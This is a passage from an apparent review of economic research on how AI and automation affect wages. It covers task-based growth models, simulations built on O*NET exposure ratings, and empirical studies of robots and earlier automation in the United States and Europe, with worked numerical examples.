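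If tasks are complements, machines eventually take over nearly all of them. Wages rise at first, then stop growing because the productivity and displacement effects cancel out. The wage always equals the cost of having a machine do the hardest task it has taken over so far, so it can rise without limit only if machines fall ever further behind at that task compared with other tasks. But when machines get better at translation, demand rises for the work people still do, and doing more of that work produces more data for machines to learn from. Complementarity raised wages in the translation example because the list of human tasks was fixed. Here it raises wages for a while, then directs the machines' learning towards the tasks people still do.

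Wages grow without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1/η and machines differ enough in how well they learn different tasks. Firms then concentrate machines on the tasks that already have the most data, and machines never catch up at the rest. The paper's illustrations set η at 0.2, which requires an elasticity above 5, but Jones and Tonetti estimate the elasticity at 0.3. Even when both conditions hold, full automation follows if data about one task helps machines with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

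But full automation can take a very long time. Without investment in new machines, and with η at 0.2, it eventually takes 15 times as long as the economy has already been running to halve the share of tasks that people do. If people do invest, output grows explosively while wages still stagnate.

### When only people can build AI

Jackson and Kanik reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that only people build AI. In their model the labour share is always 100 percent, and automation only changes how different kinds of workers divide the income.

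In the illustration where replaceable workers' pay falls by 45 percent before recovering, replaceable workers, AI specialists and everyone else each start with a third of income. After the fall, replaceable workers get a constant sixth of income for helping to build AI, and the specialists get half. AI must then become about six times more productive before replaceable workers earn as much as they did at the start.

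Retraining replaceable workers as specialists doesn't narrow the pay gap between the two groups while AI is taking over. Having more specialists lowers specialists' pay and makes AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the remaining replaceable workers by the same proportion. Retraining still helps those who switch.

If AI could build AI, this model would no longer give grounds for optimism about wages. Replaceable workers would need other work that still required people.

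### What each set of assumptions implies

| Assumptions | Wage in the long run | Labour share | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some tasks always need people, and investment keeps well ahead of automation | Grows with output | Settles above zero | Korinek and Suh |
| The same, but investment barely keeps up | Grows more slowly than output | Falls to zero | Korinek and Suh |
| The same, but automation outruns investment | Collapses to what a machine earns | Falls to zero | Korinek and Suh |
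| One fast wave of automation, then a long tail of human tasks | Collapses, then recovers | Falls, then recovers | Korinek and Suh |
| Machines learn to do every task | Collapses to what a machine earns | Falls to zero | Korinek and Suh |
| AI can do all work, and only compute and labour are scarce | Settles at the cost of replacing people with compute | Falls to zero | Restrepo |
| The same, and AI does research too | Grows more slowly than output | Falls to zero | Restrepo |
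| Machines learn from data, and tasks are complements | Rises, then stagnates | Falls to zero | Farboodi and colleagues |
| Machines learn only from data about the same task, and tasks are close substitutes | Grows without limit | Falls to zero | Farboodi and colleagues |
| People build AI, and replaceable workers can help | Replaceable workers' pay dips once, then grows with output | 100% | Jackson and Kanik |
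| Only specialists can build AI | Replaceable workers' pay keeps falling | 100% | Jackson and Kanik |

### Will some tasks always need people?

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society may reserve for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But they also describe how such jobs could disappear. Human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges turned out to be much fairer, and a robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

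Thompson and colleagues give sport as a stronger example. People watch athletes because athletes struggle, so a machine that ran faster would not serve the same purpose. Thompson and colleagues add that the rest of the economy can grow without limit even if people continue to do such work.

For wages to keep rising, some human work must survive and people must be willing to pay more for it as they get richer. Suppose machines make everything else ten times more plentiful while the amount of human work stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, the pay for human work still roughly triples, although its share of income falls. If the elasticity is 0.5, pay rises much more and labour ends up with nearly all income. Wages stop rising only if people will accept an AI substitute at some price, however high, as Restrepo assumes. That assumption is plausible for accounting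 but much less so for football.

Jones and Tonetti examine for how long tasks done by people could hold back the economy. If machines could do an unlimited amount of a group of tasks that accounts for a fraction s of costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only about 2 percent. If some tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at them, about half a percent a year, and the labour share would approach 100 percent.

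Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation continues. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. In both cases people remain important for decades. But these dates depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT. They also depend on the assumption that AI follows the pace of one of the two historical examples.

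### Do land, energy or chips limit the number of machines?

Korinek and Suh rerun their slowest scenario, in which wages otherwise grow forever, but add land or minerals that are in fixed supply and earn 10 percent of income. Each additional machine then has less of these to work with, so investment eventually dries up while automation continues. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. The wage floor is also lower, because machines end up earning 14 percent of their cost a year instead of 50 percent.

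Scarce resources are the most serious threat to the optimistic cases, since there will always be some. But the simulation assumes that technology never makes better use of them. Restrepo argues that AI could expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the sum of wages and income from land would rise in any case. Wages alone could still fall, however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

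A shortage of computing power, by contrast, delays automation itself. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year around 2000 but by only 8 percent a year by 2013, although chips for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that people would remain worth employing for many visual inspection tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Better algorithms, however, improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computing power would have. Past rates of progress in chips are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be cheap enough to automate a task.

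### Can new tasks appear fast enough?

In Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario, the human share of tasks would stay constant if new human tasks equal to 0.4 percent of all tasks appeared each year. The rate would have to be about 2 percent if full automation took 20 years and about 8 percent if it took five. Wages rise in the slowest scenario even without new tasks, so new tasks matter most when automation is fast and there is the least time for them to appear.

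Korinek and Suh leave out new jobs because they think these merely rearrange old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, means deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before. On this view, an AI that has mastered the parts can do the new job from the first day. In the historical cases where new occupations made up for lost ones, the machines could do only a few of the parts.

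Jones and Tonetti are cautious for a different reason. When tasks are complements, adding one might lower output, because the new task can hold up production. They treat most innovations as better ways of doing old tasks, as when the tractor replaced the ox for tilling soil. A new kind of work would then help workers only if people did it better or more cheaply than AI, and kept that advantage long enough to make the work worth learning.

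## Simulations that put numbers on AI's effect on wages

In economists' simulations, AI raises the average wage by anywhere from almost nothing to 28 percent. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about whether AI takes over tasks or helps people do them, and how much cheaper than people it is. The data on real workers mainly affect who gains and who loses in the simulations.

### Fitting a task model to data

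To forecast with a task model, economists need a value for every parameter. They estimate some values from records of pay and jobs and take others from earlier studies. They also need a list of the tasks AI can do. Past records don't contain one, so they usually ask a language model.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. It finds, for example, that changing occupation costs a worker as much as a 29 percent pay cut. The paper borrows the elasticities of substitution between the tasks in a job (0.49, so the tasks are complements) and between occupations (1.57), as well as the assumption that AI does a task for 27 percent less than a worker. The remaining inputs, including which tasks AI can do alone and how much time it saves on the others, come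 from language models.

### Lists of tasks that AI can do

Most such lists start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations in about 19,000 short task statements, such as "Compute payment schedules." In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate how far language models could do each task. Researchers average the scores across each occupation's tasks and call the result the occupation's exposure to AI.

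Estimates of the share of tasks AI can do depend on the question asked. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, asked GPT-4o whether AI could carry out each task and got a yes for about a third. Althoff and Reichardt asked the same model a stricter question, counting a task only if AI could do at least 90 percent of it, and got 22 percent.

Agreement between raters is also less impressive than it looks. Althoff and Reichardt's main ratings match Eloundou's on 89 percent of tasks. But two raters who each picked about a fifth of the tasks at random would still agree on 66 percent, because both would leave out most tasks. When Althoff and Reichardt asked two models to assume rapid AI progress, the models' ratings differed on more than a quarter of the tasks.

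Althoff and Reichardt's estimates of time saved, which come from a language model, are about right on average but barely distinguish one kind of work from another. They compare the estimates with 20 experiments, in which the effect of AI ranged from 19 percent slower to 65 percent faster. The model's estimate was 30 percent in 17 of the 20 cases.

Exposure scores also ignore the order in which people do tasks. Suppose a job has three steps that each take 20 minutes by hand, and asking an AI and checking its answer takes 15 minutes. If the steps are scattered through the day, AI saves 5 minutes on each. If they follow one another, one request and one check can cover all three, which saves 45 minutes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for fewer steps where the exposed ones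 are scattered. They got the order of the steps from GPT, so this evidence also relies on a language model's judgement.

Their theory also suggests that gains may come in jumps. A longer chain of steps is more likely to go wrong somewhere, so small improvements in AI may change nothing until it is reliable enough for a firm to reorganise the work. A simulation that adds up savings task by task would not capture these jumps.

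### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

The best-known early forecast, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), uses a formula that anyone can check by hand:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it worth using for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on the tasks it affects, or about 14 percent of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by this total saving gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. If the supply of machines is elastic, the average wage rises by the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60 percent, it would rise by about 1.1 percent.

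The inputs are now out of date. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system adapted to its own task, whereas one language model can do thousands of tasks. The cost saving came from chatbots much weaker than the systems of 2026. With Althoff and Reichardt's inputs for moderate AI progress, 22 percent of tasks and a 27 percent saving, the same formula gives 6 percent. The 27 percent is still the old cost saving, which Althoff and Reichardt took from Acemoglu.

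### Two clerks in the same job

A high exposure score doesn't mean that everyone in the occupation will lose. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, including the ones that person is bad at. When AI takes over one of them, the worker spends the time on the others. The effect on pay is

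change in log wage = change common to the occupation + t × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

where t is the share of working time that the automated task used to take.

Suppose financial clerks spend a fifth of their time on records and the rest with customers, and a typical clerk earns $25 an hour. Ann is 50 percent better than a typical clerk at records and no better with customers, so she earns $27.11. Ben is 50 percent better with customers and typical at records, so he earns $34.58. Then AI takes over the records, at a cost that leaves the typical clerk's pay unchanged. Ann's pay falls to $25 because AI now does the work she was better at. Ben's rises to $37.50 because he now spends all his time with customers.

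To apply this to a whole economy, Freund and Mann had to find out how good people are at each task, which no survey records. They first used language models and a clustering algorithm to sort 18,796 O*NET tasks into 38 groups by the skills they need. Another language model then wrote time diaries for 93 occupations. These diaries broadly match a German survey in which workers reported how they spent their time.

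They then inferred skills from the careers of 6,033 people in the 1979 survey. If software engineers only write code, someone's pay as an engineer shows how well they code. If the same person later works as an economist, who writes both code and papers, the new salary shows how well they write papers. Most people never make such a move, but staying in one job is also evidence, since someone who coded very well would probably have become an engineer.

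The method has to estimate a lot from the data, since the averages, spreads and correlations of 38 skills come to 779 numbers. Freund and Mann tested it on simulated workers with known skills, and it recovered those skills well. This shows that the method works if the model is right, but people also choose jobs for reasons that the model represents only as random tastes.

### Who gains and who loses

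In the main scenario, AI takes over all work in the group "processing and analyzing records" and is only just good enough for every firm to use it. Average pay rises most in the occupations that did the most of this work, such as financial clerks, but mainly because different people now do the job. People who were already in an occupation lose pay on average, and they lose more the more exposed the occupation is.

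The biggest losers are people like Ann, who chose the job because they were good with records. Many of them leave, and their next-best job pays less. Workers who stay tend to gain, as Ben does. The biggest winners are people whose poor record-keeping had kept them in other occupations and who now move into the job. Drawing on an example from teaching, Freund suggested in an interview for McKay (2026), *How much of your job will AI take over?*, that economics might attract more people who are good at having ideas if the tedious parts of mathematics mattered less.

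Skill with records varies much more from person to person than skill at physical labour. Freund and Mann conclude that an occupation's average pay is a worse guide to what happens to its workers under AI than it was under industrial robots.

The model makes changing occupations too easy. In a typical year only 18 percent of its workers stay in their occupation, compared with 63 percent in the survey, so it probably overstates what newcomers gain. It also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so clerks can produce much more without their work becoming cheaper, and the model leaves out the benefit to everyone else of cheaper clerical work.

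The version that Freund and Mann (2026) presented in June drops the fixed prices and has AI take over part of every group of tasks, in proportion to the group's exposure. These changes altered some results. Moderate exposure now raises people's pay on average, because AI leaves them more time for what they do best. High exposure lowers it, because AI takes over what they do best. Both the largest gains and the largest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose stay because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would otherwise move to. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, but the average change at any level of pay is at most a few percent.

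### AI that makes tasks easier

Althoff and Reichardt get much larger numbers because the AI in their model does more than take over tasks. The table shows their assumptions for moderate progress and how each effect alone would change the average wage.

| Effect of AI | Assumption | Change in average wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation: people do their tasks faster | Saves 23% of the time on tasks people keep | +22% |
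| Automation: AI does the task alone | 22% of tasks | +8% |
| Simplification: the task needs less skill | Skill requirements fall by 24% | −3% |
| All together | | +28% |

Simplification means that AI lowers the skill a task requires. The model gives each worker a level in five skills and each task a required level in each skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker one step short in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at the task than a fully qualified worker, and a worker two steps short is 16 percent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the worker who was two steps short becomes 14 percent more productive, the worker who was one step short becomes 4.5 percent more productive, and workers who were already qualified gain nothing.

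Inequality falls in the simulation because of simplification, which makes less-skilled workers better at their own jobs and lets them enter jobs that used to be closed to them. The 90-10 ratio, which compares the pay of someone near the top with that of someone near the bottom, drops by 13 percent with slow progress, 24 percent in the moderate scenario and 33 percent with rapid progress. Without simplification it would rise slightly. The new entrants lower average pay in the jobs they join, so the occupations that grow most are often the ones whose relative pay falls most.

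When AI simplifies tasks in this model, the average wage falls because people learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them. They learn less from easier tasks, and over a career the lost skill outweighs the gain from easier work. Verbal skills fall most, from 3.6 to 3.3 on the seven-point scale.

Job adverts offer some evidence of simplification. Since 2022 they have used less specialist vocabulary in the occupations where Althoff and Reichardt's ratings predict the most simplification. In the newer version of Freund and Mann's model, the return to social skills rises because AI leaves people with more social tasks, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's model it falls because AI also makes those tasks easier. The result depends heavily on whether AI can, for example, turn a poor negotiator into a decent one, and the simulations take the answer from language models' ratings.

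### The cost of adopting AI

The 28 percent figure assumes that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt also run a version in which a firm that uses AI loses part of a worker's output to training and reorganisation. They infer the size of this loss from 2024 surveys, in which fewer people used AI at work than the model predicted without it. The loss that would explain the gap is 28 percent of output for the workers who learn most slowly and 22 percent for the fastest. With these losses included, the average wage rises by only 0.3 percent, although the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent.

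This is probably too pessimistic for the long run. In the model, the firm pays the adoption cost for as long as the worker uses AI, but much of the training and reorganisation happens only once. People may also have used AI little in 2024 because it was new. Still, the estimated gain depends far more on the adoption cost than on any of the carefully estimated skills.

### How easily workers can move

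Fan's simulation measures how well people can escape a fall in demand for their work by changing occupations. It places occupations on a map according to how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill they need, and people mostly move between neighbouring occupations. AI mostly affects cognitive work, so it tends to hit an occupation and its neighbours together. An accountant whose pay falls could become a financial analyst, but AI affects analysts as well.

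About 40 percent of any shift in demand between occupations becomes a difference in pay. If AI lowers the demand for accountants by 10 percent relative to electricians, accountants' relative pay falls by about 4 percent. Workers recover only about a fifth of their losses by changing occupation. If AI spread as widely by 2030 as earlier automation did over decades, workers would have less time to move, and at first less than a third of the shift in demand would lead to job changes instead of pay differences.

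Fan used people's responses to earlier automation, which mainly affected manual work, to estimate how readily they move between jobs. In these estimates, cognitive skills transfer between jobs more easily than manual skills, but nobody has yet observed many people moving out of cognitive work because of AI.

### How the assumptions shape the results

| Simulation | How AI enters | Supply of machines | Horizon | Result for wages |
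| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Cheaper tasks, through takeover or help to workers | Elastic, for the wage figure | 10 years | Average up about 1% |
| Freund and Mann, 2025 version | Takeover of one group of tasks, just past break-even | Elastic | 3–5 years | Workers already in exposed jobs lose on average, newcomers gain |
| Freund and Mann, 2026 version | Partial takeover of every group of tasks, just past break-even | Elastic | Long run, with fixed skills | Moderate exposure raises pay, high exposure lowers it |
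| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate progress | Takeover at a 27% saving, help to workers, easier tasks | AI's cost tied to the wage | Long run, over whole careers | Average up 28%, 90-10 ratio down 24% |
| The same, with adoption costs | The same, but using AI costs 22–28% of output | The same | The same | Average up 0.3%, 90-10 ratio down 15% |
| Fan | Takeover of about a third of tasks | Elastic | Long run, and a path to 2030 | 40% of shifts in demand end up in relative pay |

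When simulations model AI as taking over workers' tasks, the average wage effect depends largely on how much cheaper AI is assumed to be than workers. If all occupations were alike, Althoff and Reichardt's figures for automation would imply a wage gain of about 7 percent, close to the 8 percent in their full model. The gain would be zero if AI cost the same as workers and about 14 percent if it cost half as much. Freund and Mann assume that AI is only just worth using for firms, so the average wage can hardly change, and the interesting results are about individual workers.

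When AI is modelled as helping workers, the average wage must rise, and relative pay depends on how easily customers substitute one occupation's output for another's. In the earlier example, drillers gained nothing from a better drill because tasks were strong complements. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, occupations are mild substitutes, so workers whom AI makes faster keep a little of their gain.

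Neither simulation includes deepening. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, no tasks are automated before AI arrives, and in Freund and Mann's, older machines never improve. But AI can also make existing software and machinery work better, which should raise wages according to the theory, so both may understate the wage gains.

Other assumptions push the results up. All the simulations leave out the fall in everyone's wages seen in the translation example, because their machines don't get more expensive as firms compete for them. Althoff and Reichardt's model allows for a limited supply of machines, but they fix AI's cost at 27 percent below that of labour, whatever the demand. They and Freund and Mann also assume perfectly competitive pay, so no one has a wage premium to lose. Chips are scarce and many office jobs pay a premium, so the average wage could fall even if every number both papers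 estimated from workers' careers were correct.

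## Statistical studies of earlier automation

American workers whose tasks machines took over have fallen well behind other workers in pay, as the theory predicts. Their pay may also have fallen in absolute terms, but this is less certain because economists need a model to estimate it. There is hardly any evidence on the theory's other prediction, that wages recover as the same machines improve.

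### Lost tasks and pay in 500 groups of workers

Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and country of birth. They compared the change in each group's hourly pay between 1980 and 2016 with how much of its work machines took over.

No survey records how many tasks each group of workers lost to automation, so "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) estimates the losses from industry data. When machines take over tasks, labour's share of the industry's income falls. That share can also fall for other reasons, so the paper counts only the part of the fall predicted by an industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. These three explain about half of the differences between industries in how much labour's share fell. The paper then assumes that automation affects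 only routine jobs, meaning the third of occupations with the most routine work, and affects everyone in an industry's routine jobs equally.

Suppose a group earns 40 percent of its pay in car factories and 60 percent in shops. Automation has lowered the labour share by 30 percent in car factories and by 10 percent in shops. In the car factories, the group gets 1.5 times as much of its pay from routine jobs as the average worker there, and in the shops it is average. The group's loss is then

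0.4 × 1.5 × 30% + 0.6 × 1 × 10% = 24% of its tasks

By this measure, the average American worker lost 19 percent of their tasks between 1980 and 2016. Groups without a college degree lost 20 to 30 percent, while graduates lost very little.

Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated how many new tasks each group gained by counting the new job titles in official lists of occupations. The table shows how a group's pay and hours changed, relative to other groups, when it lost or gained a tenth of its tasks.

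| | Hourly pay | Hours worked per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines take over 10% of the group's tasks | −12% | −8.2% |
| The group gains 10% more new tasks | +8.5% | +26% |

Together, the two measures explain 67 percent of the differences in pay growth between groups, and automation alone explains 46 percent. Once Acemoglu and colleagues control for these measures, a group's education, its sex and how well its industries did explain almost nothing more.

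Controlling for education, sex and the growth of different industries hardly changes the pay estimates but has a large effect on the estimates for hours. The fall in hours from losing a tenth of a group's tasks more than doubles, to about 18 percent. The rise in hours from new tasks shrinks from 26 percent to about 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the link between lost tasks and pay remained after controlling for Chinese imports, offshoring, union coverage and minimum wages. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanations, but it doesn't prove that machines caused the whole pay gap.

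### Did automation lower real wages?

All these figures compare one group with another, so they leave out the productivity effect. The regression behind the table has the form

change in group's pay = constant − 1.19 × tasks lost + 0.85 × new tasks

and anything that raises everybody's pay by the same percentage goes into the constant, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out.

Suppose group A lost 25 percent of its tasks and group B lost 5 percent, and neither gained new ones. The regression implies that A's pay fell by about 24 percent relative to B's. If the constant is 40 percent, A's pay rose by 10 percent and B's by 34 percent. If it is 10 percent, A's pay fell by 20 percent and B's rose by 4 percent. The gap is the same in both cases. The constant also includes the effects of everything else that changed all workers' pay between 1980 and 2016, so its size doesn't measure the productivity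 effect either.

To estimate real wages, Acemoglu and colleagues used the wage equations from the theory of elastic machine supply. They assumed that the machines brought cost savings of 30 percent, roughly what studies of industrial robots in American factories have found. They also estimated how much displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks, and found that a group bears about 45 percent of a fall in demand for its work, while other workers bear the rest.

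They conclude that automation lowered the real wages of high-school graduates by 4.3 percent and of people who did not finish high school by 8.1 percent. They also conclude that it raised those of college graduates by 17.6 percent and of people with postgraduate degrees by 22.9 percent. If displaced workers had been unable to compete for other tasks, the losses would have been 10.1 and 16.2 percent. An earlier version of this calculation, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, gave similar results, with losses among people who did not finish high school of 8.8 percent for men and 2.3 percent for women.

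The next table shows how much each cause contributed to the growth of the average wage between 1980 and 2016, and how much of the differences between groups each explains.

| Cause | Change in average real wage | Share of differences between groups explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | +4.4% | 55% |
| New tasks | +7.1% | 9% |
| Other productivity growth within industries | +15.4% | 7% |
| Higher markups | −3.9% | 1% |
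| All together | +23.0% | 72% |

Automation explains most of the inequality but little of the growth, as one would expect from so-so machines. However, the small gain in the average wage follows almost directly from the assumed saving of 30 percent. In the model, a larger saving raises every group's wage by roughly the same percentage. A saving about twice as large would have prevented any wage loss for high-school graduates, and one nearly three times as large would have done the same for people who didn't finish high school. With no saving, both groups would have lost about another 4 percent. The finding that automation lowered some groups' real wages therefore depends on a saving estimated for robots, although much of the automation in these years was software.

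The model also overpredicts growth in the average wage. It predicts 23 percent, but after adjusting for changes in who was working, the average wage grew by only about 5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that something the model leaves out held wages down, such as the loss of jobs that paid a premium. If so, automation may have hurt workers more than the estimates imply.

They acknowledge two other problems. The number of educated workers grew greatly after 1980, which should have lowered their pay relative to everyone else's. Since it rose instead, demand must have shifted towards them by far more than the change in pay suggests. Automation explains only about 15 percent of that larger shift, and the model leaves 82 percent unexplained. Hours worked also fell more than expected. In a competitive labour market, with ordinary estimates of how readily people change their hours, losing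 10 percent of tasks should reduce hours by at most 5 percent, but the study's estimates centre on 14 percent.

### New tasks

Wages have risen in the long run despite automation, and the main competing explanations are better machines and new tasks. By the count of job titles, the average American worker gained new tasks equal to 22 percent of their old ones between 1980 and 2016, and lost 19 percent to machines. In occupations where the share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher, total pay grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster.

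The new tasks mostly went to people other than those who had lost tasks to automation. Educated workers lost the fewest tasks and gained the most new ones. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that new tasks raised every group's real wage while slightly widening the gaps between groups.

According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that did not exist before 1970. These jobs tended to pay more than additional jobs in existing occupations because they required knowledge that few people had yet.

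Measurements of new tasks are cruder than those of automation. A new job title may only be a new name for an old job, and Acemoglu and colleagues have to assume that each new title adds the same amount of work. Their count uses lists from 1977, 1991 and 2000, so it misses titles that appeared later. Nobody has measured how much new tasks save, so they assume 30 percent to match the figure for automation.

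### Industrial robots in local labour markets

The best-known study of a single technology is *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compares commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, between 1990 and 2007. Some industries, above all car making, adopted many more robots than others, so areas where many people built cars were more exposed than areas where many worked in offices. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each area's exposure from the mix of industries it already had and the advance of robots in each industry.

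In "Robots and Jobs" (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured robot use in European countries that were ahead of the United States, because it reflects advances in the technology more than conditions in American industry. Robot purchases by American firms would have been a misleading measure, since a firm that is doing well for other reasons may buy more robots. They also checked that the most exposed areas had not already been declining before 1990.

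One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages in an area by about 0.8 percent relative to other areas, and the share of people with a job by about 0.4 percentage points. If robots make cars cheaper, people all over the country benefit, but comparing areas cannot detect that shared gain, just as comparing groups of workers cannot. As WITA's *Robots and jobs* explains, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which areas specialise in different industries and trade with each other, so it can separate the local displacement effect from the productivity effect elsewhere.

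After this adjustment, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the average American wage by 0.42 percent and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points. On a wage of $30 an hour, the loss is about 13 cents. The fall in employment equals two jobs per thousand adults, or about 3.3 per thousand workers, which is where Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gets its claim that each robot replaced 3.3 workers. The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), put the fall in wages at 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

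The local figures are more reliable than the national ones, which depend on the model. The national wage fall of 0.42 percent is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that automation as a whole raised the average wage by 4.4 percent. The 4.4 percent comes from a model with elastic machine supply and competitive markets, in which a new machine cannot lower the average wage. The average wage can fall only if at least one of these assumptions fails, for example because capital is scarce. Economists therefore disagree about whether past automation lowered the average wage partly because they made different assumptions about the supply of machines.

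### Robots in Europe

Robots appear to have harmed workers less in Europe. Restrepo reviews a study of Germany by Dauth and colleagues, which used almost the same method and found that each additional robot removed about two factory jobs, similar to the American number. But total employment in the exposed regions didn't fall, because young people starting work found jobs in business services instead.

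Restrepo suggests that German regions kept more of the productivity gain because many of the firms that build and install robots are there. If so, the difference between Germany and the United States would support the theory, since displacement was similar and only the productivity effect was larger in Germany. But this explanation is a guess, and the two countries also differ in other ways, including their unions and apprenticeships.

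Graetz and Michaels compared industries across a broader set of European countries. When an industry went from no robots to as many as car makers use, value added per worker roughly doubled or tripled, while average pay rose by about 10 percent. So workers still in the industry gained a little, and labour's share of income fell sharply. The study doesn't show what happened to the people who had left.

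Studies of other machines also have mixed results. Computer-controlled machine tools spread through American metalworking from the 1970s. Where they spread most, metalworking employment fell, but other local manufacturers expanded, so total factory employment didn't fall.

### Why firms that buy robots hire more people

Firms that buy robots usually end up with more workers. In France, Spain and Denmark, adopters increased their sales or value added by 20 to 25 percent and their employment by about 10 percent. These figures cover only the firms that adopted robots, so they do not show whether robots increase employment overall.

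Restrepo's version of the task model explains why this tells us little about workers in general. For one firm,

change in employment = (ε − σ) × cost saving − fraction of tasks lost

where ε is the percentage by which the firm sells more when its price falls by 1 percent, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, here 0.5.

Suppose a furniture maker buys robots that take over 13 percent of its workers' tasks and cut its total costs by 3 percent. Customers can easily switch between furniture makers, so ε is 8. The firm's employment rises by 7.5 × 3 − 13 = 9.5 percent and its revenue by 21 percent. Both increases are close to what the studies found.

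Once all the other furniture makers buy the same robots, no firm can undercut the others, and the industry sells more only if people want more furniture. If a 1 percent fall in the price of furniture leads people to buy 1 percent more, ε for the industry is 1, and employment changes by 0.5 × 3 − 13 = −11.5 percent. The first firm had added workers by taking sales from its rivals, and studies from France and Spain do find that competitors shrink when a firm adopts robots.

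Firms that bought robots may also have been growing faster than other firms before adopting them, as they were in the United States. If so, even a comparison between firms overstates the effect of robots on employment.

A firm's growth does not necessarily protect its existing workers either. Bessen and colleagues followed Dutch workers whose employers made a large investment in automation. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, more of them left their employer, and over five years they lost a total of about 10 percent of a year's income.

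Younger people seem to adapt more easily. When American cities replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. Women who already had these jobs were 8 percentage points less likely to be working later, and many of those who found work moved to lower-paid occupations. Women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to work as earlier entrants had been, because they went into other jobs. This supports Caselli and Manning's idea that people can choose among occupations in the long run, but mostly for people entering the labour market.

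### When machines take the easy tasks or the hard ones

The effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over, as well as how many. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The pay of accounting clerks rose by 39 percent after inflation while their number fell by 32 percent. The pay of inventory clerks fell by 13 percent after inflation while their number rose by 175 percent.

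Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on an occupation's wages depends on the difficulty of the tasks it removes. Accounting software took over clerks' filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and employers had to pay them more. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting and shelving, so more people competed for the job and wages fell.

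The simple task model does not easily explain either case, because it predicts that losing tasks reduces demand for a group's work, so pay and employment fall together. Autor and Thompson add an effect on supply. Automation also changes who is qualified for the job, and that moves pay and employment in opposite directions.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task requires from the words in its description. A task described in rare, specialised terms probably requires more specialised knowledge than one described in everyday words. They followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent. Pay fell by a similar amount when the required expertise dropped, and employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. The number of tasks had a separate effect, in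 line with older theory. Occupations that gained tasks had higher pay and more workers.

Thompson uses taxi driving as his example of a job that lost its hardest part, since satellite navigation replaced knowledge of the streets. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson described the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers". Ride-hailing apps spread at around the same time and made it easier to become a driver in other ways, so navigation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

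Part of the change in clerks' average pay probably came from changes in who did the jobs. Autor and Thompson's theory implies that the least expert accounting clerks leave, so those who stayed may have gained less than 39 percent. Similarly, experienced inventory clerks may have lost less than 13 percent.

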